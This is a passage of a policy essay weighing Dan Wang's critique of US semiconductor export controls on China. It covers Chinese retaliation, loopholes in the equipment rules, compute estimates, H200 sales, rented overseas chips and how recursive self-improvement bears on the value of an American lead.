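The longer-term worry is that China's own suppliers will improve by serving the market that American firms have left. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* makes this argument about high-end chips. Balbontin (2025), writing for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, goes further and argues that Huawei is more innovative than it was before the restrictions and that sanctions often hurt American competitiveness more than China's. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's phone sales up to 2023, although the company's recovery since then makes it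 more plausible.

### Chinese retaliation

Wang didn't expect an obvious response from Beijing in October 2022, because the Communist Party was about to hold its five-yearly congress and the effects of the rules would take months to appear. He also pointed to Beijing's "strategic forbearance" during President Trump's first trade war, when it mostly left companies such as Apple, Intel and Qualcomm alone. Beijing wanted foreign investment. Wang called big businesses China's "last and best friends" in Washington, and Beijing had noticed that those with a lot at stake in China would lobby for better relations.

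China's restraint lasted about seven months. In May 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. In July it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In August Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, after failing to get approval from Chinese regulators. These steps were still fairly cautious. Chinese buyers could get memory chips from South Korea instead of Micron, and Beijing made no comparable move against Apple or Tesla.

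China applied much stronger pressure in 2025. Wang writes that Xi Jinping denied rare earth magnets to most of the world, threatening many kinds of manufacturing, and that Trump quickly withdrew tariffs of about 150 percent. That dispute was over tariffs, so it isn't a cost of the chip controls.

China's next round of controls is easier to connect to the US export controls. Washington issued the Affiliates Rule at the end of September, and China announced much broader rare earth controls in early October. Both governments suspended their measures in November after Trump and Xi reached a deal. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the rare earth controls frightened Washington into a détente over technology. Estevez also expected the deal to prevent significant changes to US export controls in 2026. Washington's November rule on remote access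 suggests the détente has limits.

Wang was nevertheless struck by Beijing's "relative restraint" in 2025. China has near-monopolies in batteries, electronics and many drug ingredients as well as rare earths, and it could have withheld heart medicines. This restraint was much weaker than the kind Wang described in 2022, when Beijing avoided harming foreign companies because it wanted their investment and their help in Washington. By 2025 it was willing to threaten their factories, and it held back only by not using its other near-monopolies. The United States can reduce its exposure by developing other sources of rare earths, but Asia Society expects that duplicating even some of the supply chain will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

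### Were the equipment controls too loose?

Many supporters of the controls accept that SMIC advanced and blame how Washington wrote the rules. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it promised to refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Hardly any equipment fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers can sometimes use more than 90 percent of their tools for both these chips and older generations. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

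By October 2022, SMIC already had nearly all the machines it needed to make 7-nanometre chips, and it had been developing the process used for the Mate 60 Pro's chip since at least early 2020. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, with some deliveries allowed until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up on machines.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) argued that the controls were failing. It accused SMIC of buying tools for 28-nanometre production, which the rules allowed, and using them at 7 nanometres. CSIS heard conflicting accounts of this. One industry source called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false.

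ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* instead criticizes Washington for restricting one item at a time, which gives China the chance to replace each in turn. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) concludes that the controls slowed China but that older chipmaking equipment is now helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware.

No evidence could count against this view if its supporters took every Chinese failure as proof that the controls work and every success as proof that they need tightening. Two cases help to test it. The Dutch government intervened when ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China and SMIC was planning to develop a process for them with European laboratories. SMIC never got an EUV machine, and in 2026 its best volume process is still 7-nanometre class. YMTC had been preparing for more than three years when the United States cut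 it off in December 2022, and it could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines. It was reportedly restarting advanced production within a year. The cases suggest that a ban can hold for years if it comes early and includes every supplier, but that a strict ban by the United States alone mostly shifts orders to other suppliers.

This is awkward for Wang as well as for Washington. SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor with foreign machines, and CSIS's sources said that Chinese toolmakers together couldn't supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. The phone is therefore better evidence of gaps in the controls than of Chinese firms replacing American technology. The evidence fits Wang's idea of process knowledge better, since CSIS judges that SMIC lacked skill and experience in 2021 with the equipment it already owned. Tighter rules in 2020 would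 have left its engineers with fewer machines to practise on, but new rules can't undo what they have learned since.

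## Whether the controls slow China's AI

In 2023 Wang was puzzled by Chinese AI. China had many leading researchers with papers and patents, and the Politburo had held study sessions on AI. "Now where are the results?" he asked in the Noahpinion interview. Chinese firms were good at facial recognition, but they had released none of the text and image generators that were exciting the public elsewhere. Wang wondered whether they were busy with secret government projects, and doubted that such projects would work if the firms weren't learning from the market.

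Wang wrote in his 2025 letter that American reasoning models were still more sophisticated than those of DeepSeek or Qwen, two of China's best-known model makers, but that China was behind, though "not by years." The gap sometimes narrowed a bit and sometimes widened a bit. The Chinese labs also let anyone download and run many of their models, which had won them customers abroad, including some American technology companies.

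This is odd if chips are one of the two fields in which China is far behind, because advanced AI depends on chips. Either the controls have done little to slow Chinese labs, or the labs have found ways around the shortage. In the letter, Wang doesn't try to settle which is true. He asks instead how much an American lead in AI would be worth.

### The argument about time

Wang understood Silicon Valley's views on AI better once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage." The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI far more capable than people might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until the country that controlled it had a scientific lead nobody could close.

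Wang thinks this idea helps explain the October 2022 controls. If American officials believe such an advantage is within reach, they should do almost anything to get it first and keep China from getting it. The controls may well lead Chinese firms to develop substitutes, as Wang has warned since 2019, but this barely matters if the contest is over before the substitutes are ready. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes similar thinking among strategic planners, who expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "usher in the hundred-year dynasty."

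Wang could therefore be right about Chinese incentives and still have no case against the controls. He recognizes this and disputes the premise. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs build a superintelligence, so the American advantage would have to be decisive immediately. He points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 and did not bring world domination. But people who worry about superintelligence expect AI to design its own successors, which a bomb can't do.

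Wang also objects to the style of reasoning. He compares it to Pascal's Wager, with infinite stakes and no way of knowing whether they are good or bad, and complains that it makes people lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is far off. Wang seemed to recognise the difficulty around January 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He called himself "on net fairly critical" of the export controls, but when Hsu said that AI would eventually start to improve itself, Wang replied that "all bets are off" in that case and that he lacked the tools to assess it.

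### Electricity, talent and factories

The letter gives several other reasons to doubt that an American lead would last. Superintelligence will need a great deal of electricity, and China's generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024. Kyle Chan of Brookings, interviewed in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (Douthat, 2026), also described power as a major bottleneck for American data centres. Cheap power lets a Chinese company run more chips, and less efficient ones, as long as someone can make them.

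Wang also notes that many of the world's AI researchers have degrees from Chinese universities, and that some may return to China because of American immigration policy or because they would enjoy life in Shanghai more. This is the weakest of his reasons. On Manifold he cited work suggesting that about 90 percent of leading researchers had stayed in the United States. He lists access to computing power among the country's attractions, so the controls may help keep researchers there.

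The argument about how China uses AI is stronger. Wang says Chinese companies are more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence, and a country that makes most of the world's goods could use AI to produce more electronics, drones and munitions. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire argue in a forthcoming paper, which Chen discusses with Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, that the spread of AI matters more than having the most capable model. On this view, a lead of a few months in model capability is worth little to a country whose companies are slow to adopt AI. But widespread use also requires chips, because a model that serves a hundred million people needs far more computing power than one that serves a million.

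Wang wants the United States to build more power, revive its manufacturing base and work out how companies and workers can use AI, which he expects to require regulatory and legal reform. He prefers to speak of "winning the AI future" rather than winning a race, because he sees no finish line. Washington could adopt all of his proposals while keeping every export control. CSIS describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is industrial policy at home.

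### A worked example

Some invented numbers, which are not Wang's, illustrate the disagreement about time. In this example, America's AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is 100 every year. Without controls, China has 40. With controls, it has 20 for six years, then 60 because Chinese chipmakers have learned more than they would have if American chips had stayed on sale.

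| China's AI compute (United States = 100) | Years 1 to 6 | Year 7 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 40 | 40 |
| With controls | 20 | 60 |

If the decisive period falls in year 4, the controls have doubled the American lead, from 2.5 times China's compute to 5 times. If it falls in year 9, they have cut the lead from 2.5 times to about 1.7. If there is no decisive period and only total compute matters, China loses 20 a year for six years, then gains 20 a year, and has made up the loss at the end of year 12.

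Nobody knows when the decisive period will come, so a government has to bet. Let *p* be the probability that it comes in the first six years, assuming that it comes at all. If the controls reduce China's compute by *L* in the early years and increase it by *G* later, they lower its expected compute in the decisive period when *p* is greater than *G* / (*L* + *G*). With the figures in the table, *p* must be above one half. If China's later gain were only 10, *p* would have to be above one third. If China never gained, the controls would help the United States whenever the decisive period came.

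Hsu said on Manifold that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to begin improving itself in one to five years, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected five to ten. Wang had predicted in 2021 that China would probably be better off by 2031 for having faced the controls. Amodei's range falls mostly before that year, and Hassabis's mostly after it.

### How much compute China has

The early loss of computing power looks real. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario Wang criticises in the letter, estimates in *Why America Wins* that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, starts from a gap of about six to one between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms.

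Chinese production is much further behind than that. In December 2025, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2026 forecast seems to have been about right. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reports in The Information and The New York Times, puts Nvidia's output in 2026 at more than 25 times Huawei's. Huawei can increase production every year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing too. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei isn't China's only AI chip supplier.

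Huawei is designing chips faster than it can produce them. In September 2026, it said that the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, would be ready three quarters ahead of schedule (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei depends on SMIC to produce its chips, and SMIC's advanced capacity is limited.

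The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, which is a second constraint. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is developing memory in-house and linking its processors into large clusters. Clusters help make up for weaker chips, but they need more processors and memory, and Huawei is short of both. Huawei's Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best chips.

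Noah Smith, in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, separates controls on AI chips from controls on the equipment that makes them. As Wang says, a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers. But the equipment controls limit how many chips Huawei can deliver to them. In the example above, China's later gain therefore depends on those controls failing or on Chinese toolmakers replacing the blocked equipment.

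### American chips by other routes

Chinese labs have filled part of the shortage with American chips, and Washington gave them a legal way to buy them when it cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the rule would let China buy almost 900,000 chips of that class, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the maximum at one million. Either number would have added substantially to China's computing power. CFR had estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

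In the letter, Wang called President Trump "generous" with chips close to the leading edge, and gave this as another reason America's advantage in data centres might not last. But Beijing blocked the sales, and by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any H200s, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. According to Parekh, Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China. Wang does not appear to have commented publicly on the outcome of the H200 decision or on Washington's November measures.

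Angela Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe a debate in China over whether to buy the H200 or rely on domestic chips. If Beijing expected the next few years to decide the contest, it would probably have bought every chip it could. Its refusal may mean that it does not expect this, or that it does not trust Washington to keep selling.

American opponents of the sales reach the opposite conclusion from Wang about incentives. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that easing China's chip shortage gives it time to complete the move to domestic chips. If so, stopping the sales could delay self-sufficiency. This is plausible for AI labs, because a lab with too little computing power can't both redesign its software for Huawei's chips and keep up with its rivals. It is less convincing for Huawei, which gains customers when Nvidia loses them.

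Smuggling was another source until the United States cracked down on it about a year ago. Chinese companies then rented more chips in data centres abroad, which was legal. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they got as much as a quarter of their computing power this way, most notably from Malaysia. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to Parekh, and those chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026.

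The November rule on remote access targets this route. If Chinese companies lost a quarter of their compute and nothing else changed, a gap of six to one would become eight to one. The gap would widen further if American companies took over the chips that Chinese companies gave up, as the Journal suggests they might. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But existing data centres are still in their grace period, so the rule can't yet have had much effect on Chinese models.

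### Why Chinese models are still close

Wang's judgement that China is not years behind has held up so far. In May 2026 Chan put the gap at three to nine months, depending on which models had just come out. In August *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China and the advanced democracies at parity in AI models, but the democracies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. In October researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Parekh.

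China can be only months behind with a sixth of the compute partly because following takes less compute than leading, for the reason Wang gave about copying chips. A lab can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Chinese labs did this with American models until Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. That estimate isn't about chips, but it suggests that China stays close partly through access to American models.

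Chinese labs also trained on the American chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. FDD reports that the Commerce Department's suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. Kimi K3 is therefore much better evidence of what a Chinese lab can do with rented Nvidia chips than of what it could do with Huawei's.

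A model gap also doesn't measure how much a country can do with its models. Two labs might have equally good models, but the one with six times the compute can serve more users and run more experiments. Without the controls, Chinese labs might have caught up or gone ahead. CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck. The companies have some reason to exaggerate, since complaints might persuade Beijing to let them buy from Nvidia, but Huawei's admission about supply also suggests a shortage.

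A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed, but it does undercut the expectation that they would produce a lead of several years by now. Supporters can reply that the controls leaked, and the November rule will make that claim easier to test. If Chinese labs lose their rented chips and are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that a lack of compute is holding them back.

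### If AI speeds up AI research

The strongest argument for the controls depends on how AI develops from here. Rhodium Group centres the debate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Labs have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run better. Rhodium thinks models can't yet build their successors without people, but may be getting close.

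If labs succeed in automating AI research, those with more chips could run more automated researchers, and a short lead could grow quickly. If AI made research ten times faster, a lab that reached that speed three months before its rival would make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, before the rival began to speed up. The rival would also find it harder to copy the leader, which could use its best models internally and sell nothing for others to distil. Wang expects Chinese labs to follow closely, but he bases this on the recent past, when they could buy access to American models and study them within weeks of their completion.

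Anthropic and others add an argument that Wang doesn't address in the letter. They consider self-improving AI dangerous enough to need speed limits, and believe the United States can safely slow down only if China slows down too. So they want the controls to give the United States time for caution as well as a lead. On Manifold, though, when Hsu described a war game in which the American and Chinese teams agreed to slow down and inspect each other's labs, Wang's instinct was to ask why the inspections couldn't start right now.

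Rhodium's scenarios give rough figures for the trade-off in the worked example. With strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, the American lead in compute doubles to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. With a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 3 times if it grows fast.

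If Wang is completely right about incentives, strict controls cause the fast growth and loose ones cause the slow growth. In that case, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and in 2027 it is much larger under strict controls. On these figures, strict controls don't leave China better off at any point before the end of the decade. China's gain would have to come in the 2030s, when Wang has always expected most of it, but that is after Rhodium's scenarios end.
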